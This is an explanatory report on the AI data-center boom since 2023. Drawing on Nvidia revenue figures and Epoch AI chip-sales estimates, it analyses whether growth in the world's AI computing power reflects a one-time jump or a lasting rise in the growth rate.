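# The AI data-center boom of 2023 to 2025 and the growth of the world's AI computing power

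## What would distinguish a jump from faster growth

The AI data-center boom is the rapid build-up, from 2023 onward, of the buildings, power supplies and specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). It followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Nvidia, the American company whose chips supply most of the world's AI computing power, had just begun to ship a new model, the H100, and buyers wanted far more of them than it could deliver. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to figures that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, takes from Nvidia's accounts. The largest cloud companies multiplied their investment, and shortages of chip packaging and memory limited chip shipments. By the end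 of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

That total limits how much AI anyone can train and run. If demand reaches the limit, Epoch AI expects the price of the most capable systems to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models. The growth rate matters too, since forecasters often project the coming years by extending a recent trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, projects that if the observed trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will hold two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power. Such projections are very sensitive to the rate. In five years, computing power equal to 20 million H100s would grow to about 1.3 billion at 2.3-fold annual growth and 4.9 billion at threefold growth.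 Anyone who takes a rate from a period that includes 2023 therefore needs to know whether that year's surge raised the growth rate permanently or gave total computing power a one-time increase.

### Terms and units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The leading examples, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors (the H100 is a Hopper chip), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The AI compute stock is the total peak computing power of all accelerators in existence on a given date. Additions are the computing power of the accelerators sold or delivered during a period, such as a quarter or a year. Chips also break or go out of use, and the computing power lost in this way makes up retirements. One equation connects the three:

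change in the stock = additions − retirements

Additions affect the stock as deposits affect a bank balance. Doubling this year's deposits does not double the balance.

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI uses this unit in its chip-sales database and rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100e. In its table of quarterly sales, Nvidia's older A100 counts for roughly a third of an H100, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, for about two and a half.

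Additions in H100e can grow because manufacturers ship more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Additions also equal spending on accelerators multiplied by their price-performance, the peak computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has historically improved by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, additions would keep growing by about 30 percent a year even if spending stayed flat.

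H100e measures peak arithmetic speed. Processors fall short of that peak when they wait for data from memory or other chips, so useful capacity may grow faster or slower than H100e. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

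A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, where g is the growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a factor of 2.5 for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which means that it doubles every nine months. A factor of 2.3 would mean doubling in about ten months, and a factor of 3 in about seven and a half.

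### Sold, delivered and running chips

After a chip is sold, it must be delivered, installed and connected to power before it can do useful computation. Nvidia may book revenue on chips it sells to a server manufacturer before any cloud company receives them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it reported that installation took weeks. Epoch AI points out that when the grid cannot supply enough electricity, chips sit in warehouses. The sales database aims to count chips when they are delivered, even if they are not yet switched on.

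Because the stock of chips is growing so fast, even a short delay between sale and use greatly reduces the computing power running at a given time. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two.

The delay between selling chips and running them affects the growth rate much less, as long as the delay stays the same. The running stock then follows the same curve as the sold stock, a few months later. Epoch AI assumed a three-month delay when it estimated how fast the computing power in Nvidia's chips had grown since 2019. It also tried delays of one month and six, and the result stayed between 2.3x and 2.4x a year. A lengthening delay does distort the growth rate. If the sold stock triples in a year while the typical delay goes from three months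 to six, the running stock gets only nine months of that growth and multiplies by about 2.3. A power shortage could therefore make the growth of working data centers appear to slow while chip sales continued at the old pace.

Retirements matter little for now, because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of new chips. At 2.3x a year, the stock of three years ago was 1/2.3³, or about one-twelfth, of today's, so scrapping every chip more than three years old would cut the total by about 8 percent. Epoch AI considers a typical lifespan of three to six years likely. In its analysis of Nvidia's chips, growth came to 2.3x a year whether the mean life was three years or nine. Retirements would start to matter if additions stopped growing. If additions were constant and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off after five years, because each year's purchases would only replace the chips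 being retired.

### Three patterns

In a one-time jump, additions to computing power that have grown at a steady rate for years rise suddenly to a higher level, then continue growing at the old rate. On a logarithmic chart, where steady growth is a straight line, the line for additions shifts upward and continues at the same slope. The stock grows unusually fast at first, then slows toward the old rate, and ends up at a fixed multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

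A lasting change in the growth rate makes the line steeper. Additions keep growing faster than before, and the gap from the old path widens every year. The stock's growth rate rises gradually toward the new one, because chips from the slower years still make up part of the total. After a jump, the stock's growth rate instead falls toward its final level.

In a boom and bust, additions rise above the old path and later fall back to it or below it. The stock then grows more slowly than its old rate for some years, but it keeps growing as long as additions exceed retirements. This kind of bust can happen without a collapse in sales. If the old path rises 2.3x a year and additions jump to 2.5 times that path, they return to it after staying flat for about thirteen months.

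Mixtures are possible too. Additions may jump and afterwards also grow faster than they used to.

### A worked example

In this example, a stock of 100 units at the end of year 0 grows 2.3x a year, as do the annual additions to it. Epoch AI found this rate for Nvidia's chips from 2019 to 2024. That period includes the first two years of the boom, so the rate is convenient for illustration but isn't a clean measure of growth before 2023.

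Leaving out retirements, each year's stock of computing power is the previous year's stock plus the year's additions. If the stock is 100 in year 0 and has been growing 2.3x a year, it was 100/2.3 = 43.5 a year earlier, so additions in year 0 were 56.5. On the old path, additions in year 1 would be 56.5 × 2.3 = 130, and the stock would reach 230. If additions in year 1 instead jump to 2.5 times that level, they reach 325, and then grow 2.3x a year.

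| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5 | 2.3x | 100 | 2.3x |
| 1 | 325 | 5.8x | 425 | 4.3x |
| 2 | 748 | 2.3x | 1,173 | 2.8x |
| 3 | 1,719 | 2.3x | 2,892 | 2.5x |
| 4 | 3,954 | 2.3x | 6,846 | 2.4x |

Additions departed from the old rate in a single year, yet the stock grew faster than 2.3x in all four. A short formula shows why. After n years the stock equals

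2.5 × (100 × 2.3ⁿ) − 150

The first term is the old path multiplied by 2.5. The 150 is a fixed shortfall, because the jump multiplied new purchases but not the 100 units already in place. The shortfall shrinks relative to the stock as the stock grows from 425 to 6,846, so growth settles back to 2.3x.

An observer with only the stock figures could easily mistake this jump for a faster growth rate. If additions had grown threefold a year from year 1 onward, with no jump, the stock would have gone to 270, 778, 2,304 and 6,883. The last figure is within one percent of the stock after four years in the jump case. After another four years, however, the stock would reach about 196,000 units in the jump case and 556,000 under threefold growth, 2.8 times as many.

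The yearly growth factors distinguish the cases well before that. Each cell in the table below gives the growth of additions, then the growth of the stock. The boom-and-bust column assumes that additions jump as before and return to the old path in year 2.

| Year | One-time jump | Lasting change to 3x | Boom and bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8x / 4.3x | 3.0x / 2.7x | 5.8x / 4.3x |
| 2 | 2.3x / 2.8x | 3.0x / 2.9x | 0.9x / 1.7x |
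| 3 | 2.3x / 2.5x | 3.0x / 3.0x | 2.3x / 1.9x |
| 4 | 2.3x / 2.4x | 3.0x / 3.0x | 2.3x / 2.1x |

Growth in additions is a better test than growth in the stock. It returns to 2.3x in the first year after the jump, while growth in the stock is still slightly above that rate in the fourth. The stock also responds late to a bust. In year 2 of the last column, additions fall by 8 percent, but the stock still grows by 70 percent.

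Actual figures can show the same lag. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while additions grew 2.7x. Tripling means that the additions in 2025 were twice the stock at the start of that year. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, they will be five times that starting stock. Because the stock has already tripled, it would then grow by a factor of 1 + 5/3, or about 2.7, which is slower than in 2025 even though additions are still rising steeply.

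The test requires a period that begins after the jump. In the worked example, additions grow by an average of 3.1x a year from year 0 to year 3, but they don't grow at that rate in any of the three years. Published rates can also combine a jump with ordinary growth, and can confuse stock with additions. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. The regression behind that figure used the H100e sold in each quarter, which are additions, and covered a period that included the 2023 surge. A later Epoch AI estimate separates that surge, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, from growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024.

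Additions of computing power also fluctuate more than the total stock, because chip sales rise and fall with product generations. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its next generation of chips, Rubin.

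## Nvidia's data-center revenue

Nvidia reports the revenue of its Data Center division every quarter, and these reports are the longest regular record of spending on AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the division sells all of Nvidia's mainstream AI chips, but not its gaming or self-driving-car chips. Because the figures are in dollars, they measure spending on Nvidia's products but not price-performance, the other factor that determines how much computing power is added.

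Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026, for example, ran from about February 2025 to January 2026, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). Each fiscal year mostly covers the previous calendar year, so the surge of 2023 falls in fiscal 2024.

The figures in the table below come from Nvidia's annual reports and, for the unfinished fiscal 2027, from its quarterly results. The *Segment Information* note in the fiscal 2026 report lists data-center revenue of $115.2 billion for fiscal 2025, while Epoch AI's table lists $115.3 billion.

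| Fiscal year | Mostly calendar year | Data Center revenue ($ billion) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016 | 0.83 | |
| 2018 | 2017 | 1.93 | 2.3x |
| 2019 | 2018 | 2.93 | 1.5x |
| 2020 | 2019 | 2.98 | 1.0x |
| 2021 | 2020 | 6.70 | 2.2x |
| 2022 | 2021 | 10.6 | 1.6x |
| 2023 | 2022 | 15.0 | 1.4x |
| 2024 | 2023 | 47.5 | 3.2x |
| 2025 | 2024 | 115.2 | 2.4x |
| 2026 | 2025 | 193.7 | 1.7x |
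| 2027, first three quarters | 2026 | 271.9 | 2.1x |

The last growth factor compares the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 with the same quarters a year earlier.

Revenue grew by an average of 1.62x a year from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2023, and by 2.35x a year from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2026. Growth before the boom was uneven. Sales more than doubled in fiscal 2018, stalled in fiscal 2020, and more than doubled again in fiscal 2021. Part of the fiscal 2021 increase came from Nvidia's April 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The pre-boom average also depends on the starting year. It is 1.5x if measured from fiscal 2019 and 1.7x if measured from fiscal 2020.

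Revenue growth was far outside its earlier range only in fiscal 2024. Revenue grew 2.1x in 2026, a rate it had also reached before the boom, but from annual sales of $3 billion or less.

### The flat year and the forecast of May 2023

Quarterly figures show more precisely when the surge happened. Each cell below gives revenue in billions of dollars, followed by the growth factor over the same quarter a year earlier. Figures from fiscal 2025 onward come from Nvidia's table of revenue by market platform, except those for the latest quarter, which come from the results Nvidia published on November 17, 2026.

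| Fiscal year | February–April | May–July | August–October | November–January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.75 (1.8x) | 3.81 (1.6x) | 3.83 (1.3x) | 3.62 (1.1x) |
| 2024 | 4.28 (1.1x) | 10.3 (2.7x) | 14.5 (3.8x) | 18.4 (5.1x) |
| 2025 | 22.6 (5.3x) | 26.3 (2.5x) | 30.8 (2.1x) | 35.6 (1.9x) |
| 2026 | 39.1 (1.7x) | 41.1 (1.6x) | 51.2 (1.7x) | 62.3 (1.8x) |
| 2027 | 75.2 (1.9x) | 89.0 (2.2x) | 107.6 (2.1x) | |

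Data-center revenue barely changed during 2022. The highest and lowest quarters of fiscal 2023 differed by about 6 percent, and revenue fell slightly in the final quarter. Nvidia was between product generations at the time. The A100 was dominant through late 2022, according to You et al., and the H100 started shipping by October of that year.

The first public sign of the surge came on May 24, 2023, when Nvidia forecast total revenue of $11.0 billion for the quarter to July, about 50 percent more than the $7.2 billion it reported for the quarter to April. Analysts had expected a little over $7 billion for the July quarter. Data-center revenue in the April quarter was only 14 percent higher than a year earlier. Total revenue in the July quarter exceeded the forecast, reaching $13.5 billion, and data-center revenue was 2.4 times that of the previous quarter.

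The surge began partway through fiscal 2024, so it raises the annual growth factors for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Fiscal 2024 includes one quarter from before the surge, which lowers its total and makes growth in fiscal 2025 look faster. Year-over-year growth in quarterly revenue peaked at 5.3x in the quarter to April 2024 and fell to 1.6x, almost exactly the average before the boom, by the quarter to July 2025. Growth then picked up again, and by mid-2026 revenue was more than doubling each year.

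### Comparison with the old path

The path below shows how revenue would have grown without a jump, for comparison with actual revenue, as in the previous section's worked example for additions. It starts from the $3.6 billion of the quarter to January 2023 and grows by a factor of 1.62 a year, the average from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2023.

| Quarter ending | Actual revenue ($ billion) | Old path ($ billion) | Actual ÷ old path |
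|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| January 2024 | 18.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| July 2025 | 41.1 | 12.1 | 3.4 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 15.4 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 22.1 | 4.9 |

From January 2024 to October 2025 the ratio stayed between 3.1 and 3.8, which was consistent with the boom being a one-time jump in spending. The ratio has risen in every quarter since, as it would if growth were faster. But that is only four quarters, and sales had doubled in single years before 2023 without continuing at that pace.

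The size of the jump depends on where the old path starts. Revenue was flat in 2022, so some of the growth in 2023 was catching up. If the path starts from the $3.3 billion of the quarter to January 2022, revenue was 2.1 times the old path in January 2024, instead of 3.1 times, and 3.3 times the old path by October 2026. The recent rise therefore appears with either starting point. With a faster old path of 1.7x a year, the ratio in the table would still rise from 3.0 in January 2024 to about 4 in October 2026.

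From the quarter ending in January 2024 to the quarter ending in October 2026, revenue grew 1.9x a year. If price-performance also improved by 30 percent a year, Epoch AI's historical estimate, the computing power bought with that revenue grew about 2.5x a year. Before the boom, revenue grew 1.62x a year, which by the same calculation means computing power grew about 2.1x a year.

Nvidia expects growth to slow somewhat. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, forecast in November 2026 that total revenue would grow about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. That is below the current rate but above the pre-boom average for data-center revenue. Supply partly limits growth. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' own forecasts pointed to faster growth than Nvidia could deliver.

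For the quarter to January 2027, she forecast total revenue of $130 billion, 12 percent more than in the quarter before. That quarter has an extra week, because Nvidia occasionally adds a 53rd week to keep its fiscal year ending on the last Sunday in January. Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent.

Customers other than the hyperscalers now account for more than half of the annual growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that sales to these customers, which include specialised AI cloud companies, almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Sales to hyperscalers rose 71 percent to $60.1 billion. Some of the other customers' spending still depends on the hyperscalers, which rent capacity from the smaller clouds to supplement their own.

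### Compute and networking

Nvidia's Data Center revenue comes from compute, which is mainly AI processors and the systems that contain them, and networking, which is the switches, cables and other equipment that connect processors into clusters. Large clusters need networking, but it adds nothing to total computing power measured in H100e, so compute revenue is the better guide to how much computing power was added.

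| Fiscal year | Compute ($ billion) | Growth factor | Networking ($ billion) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.3 | | 3.7 | |
| 2024 | 39.0 | 3.4x | 8.6 | 2.3x |
| 2025 | 102.2 | 2.6x | 13.0 | 1.5x |
| 2026 | 162.4 | 1.6x | 31.4 | 2.4x |

During the surge, compute revenue grew faster than total data-center revenue, but networking revenue later grew faster than compute. In the quarter to January 2026, ServeTheHome reports, networking revenue was up 263 percent on a year earlier and compute revenue was up 58 percent. The site links the growth in networking to rack-scale systems such as the NVL72, in which 72 processors work closely together. Such systems need much more equipment to connect the chips.

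Growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue recovered after mid-2025, but the total can overstate growth in chip sales. Nvidia (2026) reported that compute revenue rose 77 percent to $60.4 billion in the quarter to April 2026, while data-center revenue as a whole rose 92 percent.

The gap then nearly closed. Networking revenue rose 18 percent in the next quarter, to roughly $17.5 billion, which leaves about $71.5 billion for compute. *NVDA -- FQ1 FY2027 Earnings Review*, an unofficial summary whose quarterly figures add up to Nvidia's annual totals, gives $33.8 billion for compute a year earlier, so compute revenue also more than doubled in the year to July 2026.

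Even compute revenue includes more than AI chips. You et al. estimate that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of it, with software and cloud services providing the rest. The hardware includes complete servers, whose price covers parts other than the AI chips. Nvidia's sales of stand-alone central processors for data centers, which add no AI chips, are also growing.

### Export rules and sales to China

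Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified versions of its A100 and H100 that met the rules and had slower connections between chips. It sold them until the US government banned them in October 2023. You et al. put China's share of data-center sales in that period at 19 percent.

Total data-center revenue still rose 27 percent in the quarter to January 2024, the first full quarter after the ban. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so buyers elsewhere could probably buy much of the supply that would have gone to China.

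Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip in the H100's family, and began shipping it in February 2024. The H20 brought in about 13 percent of sales until April 2025, when the US government blocked it as well. As a result, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, fell to 60.5 percent. It recovered to 72.4 percent in the following quarter.

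H20 revenue was $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. It fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Data-center revenue still grew by 5 percent, but compute revenue fell from $34.2 billion to $33.8 billion. Excluding the H20, compute revenue rose by about 12 percent. An export ban thus partly caused the slowest quarter since the surge, while buyers outside China kept increasing their purchases.

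The ban also makes growth in 2026 look faster, because it lowered revenue the year before. If Nvidia had sold another $4 billion of H20s in the quarter to July 2025, data-center revenue would have been growing 1.7x a year at that point instead of 1.6x. Growth would still have recovered a year later, but to 2.0x instead of 2.2x.

Sales to China have not recovered. In the quarter to October 2025, H20 revenue was about $50 million, according to VectorShift, which attributes the low figure to geopolitical problems and stronger Chinese competition. The US government later licensed exports of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Those sales were less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $0.9 billion.

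Nvidia now assumes no revenue from data-center compute in China in its forecasts. When the US Commerce Department issued new export controls in November 2026, Kress said she expected results to remain strong because demand far exceeded supply.

China's share of Nvidia's sales has fallen from nearly a fifth in 2023 to almost nothing. Nvidia's sales to the rest of the world have therefore grown faster than its total sales. The total also excludes whatever Chinese buyers now spend on domestic chips.

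### From dollars to computing power

Nvidia's data-center revenue figures are more reliable than any estimate of chips sold. Outside auditors check the company's annual accounts, although its quarterly statements are unaudited. The revenue series also remained consistent when Nvidia reorganised its reporting in 2026. Our World in Data compared eight quarters reported under both the old and new formats and found that Nvidia had combined its other businesses into one category but left Data Center unchanged.

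Estimating computing power from revenue requires chip prices, which Nvidia rarely publishes. The best evidence for the H100 generation is chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion outside China. That averages $25,000 per chip, though both figures look rounded. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100's price at $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after recent cuts.

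You et al. are less certain about 2023, when H100s were scarce. If Nvidia charged more during the shortage, revenue overstates the increase in chips during the surge. Price changes could soon distort the figures again, because Nvidia plans increases for early fiscal 2028 to cover the rising cost of memory.

The mix of products matters at least as much, because computing power can grow much faster than revenue when buyers move to a new generation. $1 billion buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The newer B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000 on its own and has about two and a half times the peak speed, so the same money buys the equivalent of roughly 62,000 to 83,000 H100s.

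Nvidia is also selling more of the equipment around the processors. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-center capacity at $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which includes central processors and networking. Nvidia's revenue can therefore rise faster than the power capacity of the data centers it supplies.

Nvidia's accounts do not include other companies' chips. AMD, its closest rival in selling AI processors to outside buyers, sold just over $5 billion of them in 2024. You et al. estimate that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on its TPUs that year and about $12 billion in 2025. Those sums are small compared with Nvidia's revenue, but chips that a company designs for itself can be far cheaper.

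SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon's own AI chip, the Trainium2, costs the company about $4,000. The chip has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed, so it provides roughly four times as much peak computing power per dollar as an H100 bought for $25,000. If such chips gain market share, Nvidia's revenue will increasingly understate growth in the world's computing power.

Nvidia also records revenue before its systems are in use, though the delay may be shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscale companies brought the first Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half as long as the previous generation took.

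## Estimates of chips sold and the computing power they added

Nvidia reports its revenue but not how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's database provides estimates of the number of chips sold and their computing power, by model and quarter. The 2023 surge came partly from Nvidia selling more chips and partly from the average chip being much faster. The estimates separate these two causes, which revenue figures combine.

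### From revenue to chips

You et al. start from Nvidia's compute revenue, less the 1 to 5 percent that comes from software and cloud services. They split the rest among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives have told investors about each model's share of sales. They then divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips sold, and multiply that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 to get the total in H100 equivalents (H100e).

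For example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $34.2 billion in the quarter to April 2025, or about $33.2 billion after subtracting 3 percent. Nvidia said Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of that, or about $23.2 billion. You et al. assume a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. At $37,000, the Blackwell revenue corresponds to about 628,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, so they add about 1.6 million H100e.

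Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI reassigns the chips to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. The first calendar quarter of 2025 contains the last 26 days of a fiscal quarter in which Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips, and the first 64 days of the next. Weighting the two fiscal quarters by days gives about 525,000 chips, compared with 521,000 in the database.

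Assuming constant sales blurs sudden changes. For example, Nvidia's revenue jumped in the fiscal quarter that began in May 2023, but the calendar quarter that began in April includes a month at the earlier, slower pace.

Because prices and sales shares are uncertain, the researchers use a range of values for each and simulate many combinations. They publish the median result and a range that should contain the true number with 90 percent probability. For H100s sold in the fourth quarter of 2023, the median is 422,000 and the range is 356,000 to 501,000. If the assumed price of a chip is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction for several quarters, so growth over those quarters is more certain than the number sold in any one of them.

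The last step takes each chip's speed from its specifications. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on moving data. The conversion does not count better memory. The database groups the H200 with the H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The B300, a later Blackwell model, counts for the same 2.53 H100e as the B200, although it has about 100 gigabytes more memory and costs roughly $6,000 more.

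### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Jensen Huang put sales outside China at 4 million Hopper chips, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell chips. The model by You and colleagues estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period, which ended in October 2025.

The Hopper revenue figures don't match as well. Multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share of sales gives about $126 billion, not $100 billion. At Huang's average of $25,000 per chip, that would have bought about 5 million chips, which is too many to round to 4 million. At an average of $30,000, it would have bought 4.2 million. You and colleagues suggest that some of the gap could come from rounding, server parts and sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center chip that they don't count separately.

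The close match in the number of Hopper chips is weaker evidence than an independent test, because the researchers used Huang's statement when choosing their prices. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, and fixing the error pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged.

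The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low if Huang's figure is right. The missing 460,000 chips would add about 1.2 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The comparison covers only totals over several years, so it cannot confirm that the model assigns the right number of chips to 2023.

### Nvidia's additions by quarter

The table adds up the rows for individual chip models in Epoch AI's database as of late January 2026. That edition covers Nvidia's sales only until October 26, 2025, so the figures for the final quarter come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which also measures sales in H100e. Chips and H100e are in thousands.

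| Quarter | Nvidia chips | Nvidia H100e | H100e per Nvidia chip | Google H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226 | 71 | 0.32 | |
| Q3 2022 | 221 | 74 | 0.33 | |
| Q4 2022 | 174 | 77 | 0.44 | |
| Q1 2023 | 152 | 92 | 0.60 | 25 |
| Q2 2023 | 274 | 212 | 0.77 | 33 |
| Q3 2023 | 400 | 343 | 0.86 | 51 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 | 0.96 | 84 |
| Q1 2024 | 690 | 571 | 0.83 | 121 |
| Q2 2024 | 873 | 682 | 0.78 | 142 |
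| Q3 2024 | 1,066 | 832 | 0.78 | 183 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,208 | 1,238 | 1.03 | 283 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,212 | 1,699 | 1.40 | 440 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,032 | 1,897 | 1.84 | 627 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,032 | 2,373 | 2.30 | 796 |
| Q4 2025 | | 2,960 | | 976 |

The computing power that Nvidia's chips added each quarter barely grew during 2022, then rose 5.8-fold between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the fourth quarter of 2023. Nvidia sold 2.68 times as many chips in the later quarter, and the average chip had 2.18 times the computing power because the H100 and its Chinese version, the H800, went from 19 percent of the chips to 95 percent.

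Some of the increase in chip sales was a recovery from an earlier dip. Nvidia sold fewer chips in each quarter from the middle of 2022 to early 2023, while it was replacing the A100 with the H100. From the second quarter of 2022, when Nvidia sold only A100s, the computing power added per quarter rose 6.3-fold in a year and a half, because the number of chips sold per quarter roughly doubled and the computing power per chip roughly tripled.

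The result also depends on the price of an H100 during the shortage. You and colleagues assume $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis put the price of the processors in an eight-chip server at about $24,000 each, but You and colleagues found no confirmation that buyers could get that price without buying the whole server. If Nvidia had charged $24,000 in both 2022 and 2023, additions would have risen about 6.7-fold from 2022 to 2023. At $35,000, they would have risen 5.5-fold.

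### Which part could happen again

The same calculation for later periods shows that both increases have happened again, though not together.

| Period | Growth of additions | Growth in number of chips | Growth in H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.8x | 2.7x | 2.2x |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.8x | 2.6x | 1.1x |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.9x | 1.0x | 2.9x |

In 2024 Nvidia again sold many more chips, but computing power per chip hardly changed. Most of the chips were still Hoppers, and by the fourth quarter 27 percent were H20s, the weak version for China, each counted as only 0.15 H100e. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips fell slightly, while Blackwell replaced Hopper and sales of the H20 nearly stopped. Excluding H20s, the number of chips rose 1.3-fold and computing power per chip rose 2.3-fold. In 2023, by contrast, sales volume and chip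 speed both rose steeply.

Chips were also getting faster before the boom. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has improved by about 1.6x a year since 2015. The A100 began shipping in June 2020 and the H100 a little over two years later, so at that rate the H100 should have been three times as fast. By the H100e measure, it was 3.2 times as fast. Blackwell followed about two years after the H100 and was 2.5 times as fast, almost exactly on trend. Buyers who switched to the H100 in 2023 therefore got more than two years of ordinary chip improvement within a few quarters. Such a switch can greatly raise one year's growth without changing the long-run rate.

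Faster chips may also require more manufacturing capacity. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, while a Hopper chip contains one. By that count, Nvidia sold about 1.9 million dies in the third quarter of 2025, 1.8 times as many as a year earlier, even though it sold slightly fewer chips. A Blackwell die is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100, so most of the gain from Hopper to Blackwell came from putting more silicon in each chip. Nvidia can repeat that gain only if its suppliers keep expanding their capacity.

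The number of chips sold has probably started growing again. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by July 2026, yet its compute revenue had more than doubled in a year, to about $71.5 billion a quarter. At $43,000 each, the approximate price of a B300 in Epoch AI's database, that revenue would buy about 1.7 million chips, compared with the roughly 1 million Nvidia was selling each quarter a year earlier. The 1.7 million figure is rough because compute revenue also includes server parts and central processors. If the number of chips sold keeps growing while Rubin replaces Blackwell, the two changes could together produce a smaller version of the 2023 surge.

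### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates. The top of its 90 percent range for Nvidia H100s in late 2023 is 1.4 times the bottom, while the top of most ranges in the database is about twice the bottom.

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. According to You and colleagues, custom AI processors made up 65 to 70 percent of that revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, Broadcom's other main customer for these processors, spent about $1 billion, and most of the rest came from Google.

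The researchers estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's gross margin, which they put at 50 to 65 percent. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the bottom of that range and almost $2,900 at the top. The estimated number of chips can therefore vary by more than 40 percent depending on the margin alone.

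The mix of TPU models matters even more for computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions after experts advised that Google switches production quickly from one model to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power rose by 36 percent because the revised mix included more of the recent, faster models.

The Amazon estimate changed most. You and colleagues knew of two data-center campuses, built for the AI developer Anthropic, that together held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They reasoned that these were about half of all Trainium2s, partly because Amazon's revenue from renting out the chip grew 150 percent in one quarter around the time the campuses opened. They therefore estimated a total of about 2.5 million by the end of 2025 and thought it unlikely to be below 2 million.

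Amazon later disclosed its volumes, and in March 2026 Epoch AI cut the estimate to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. At 0.67 H100e per chip, this lowered the world total by about 740,000 H100e. The two campuses apparently held almost all the Trainium2s.

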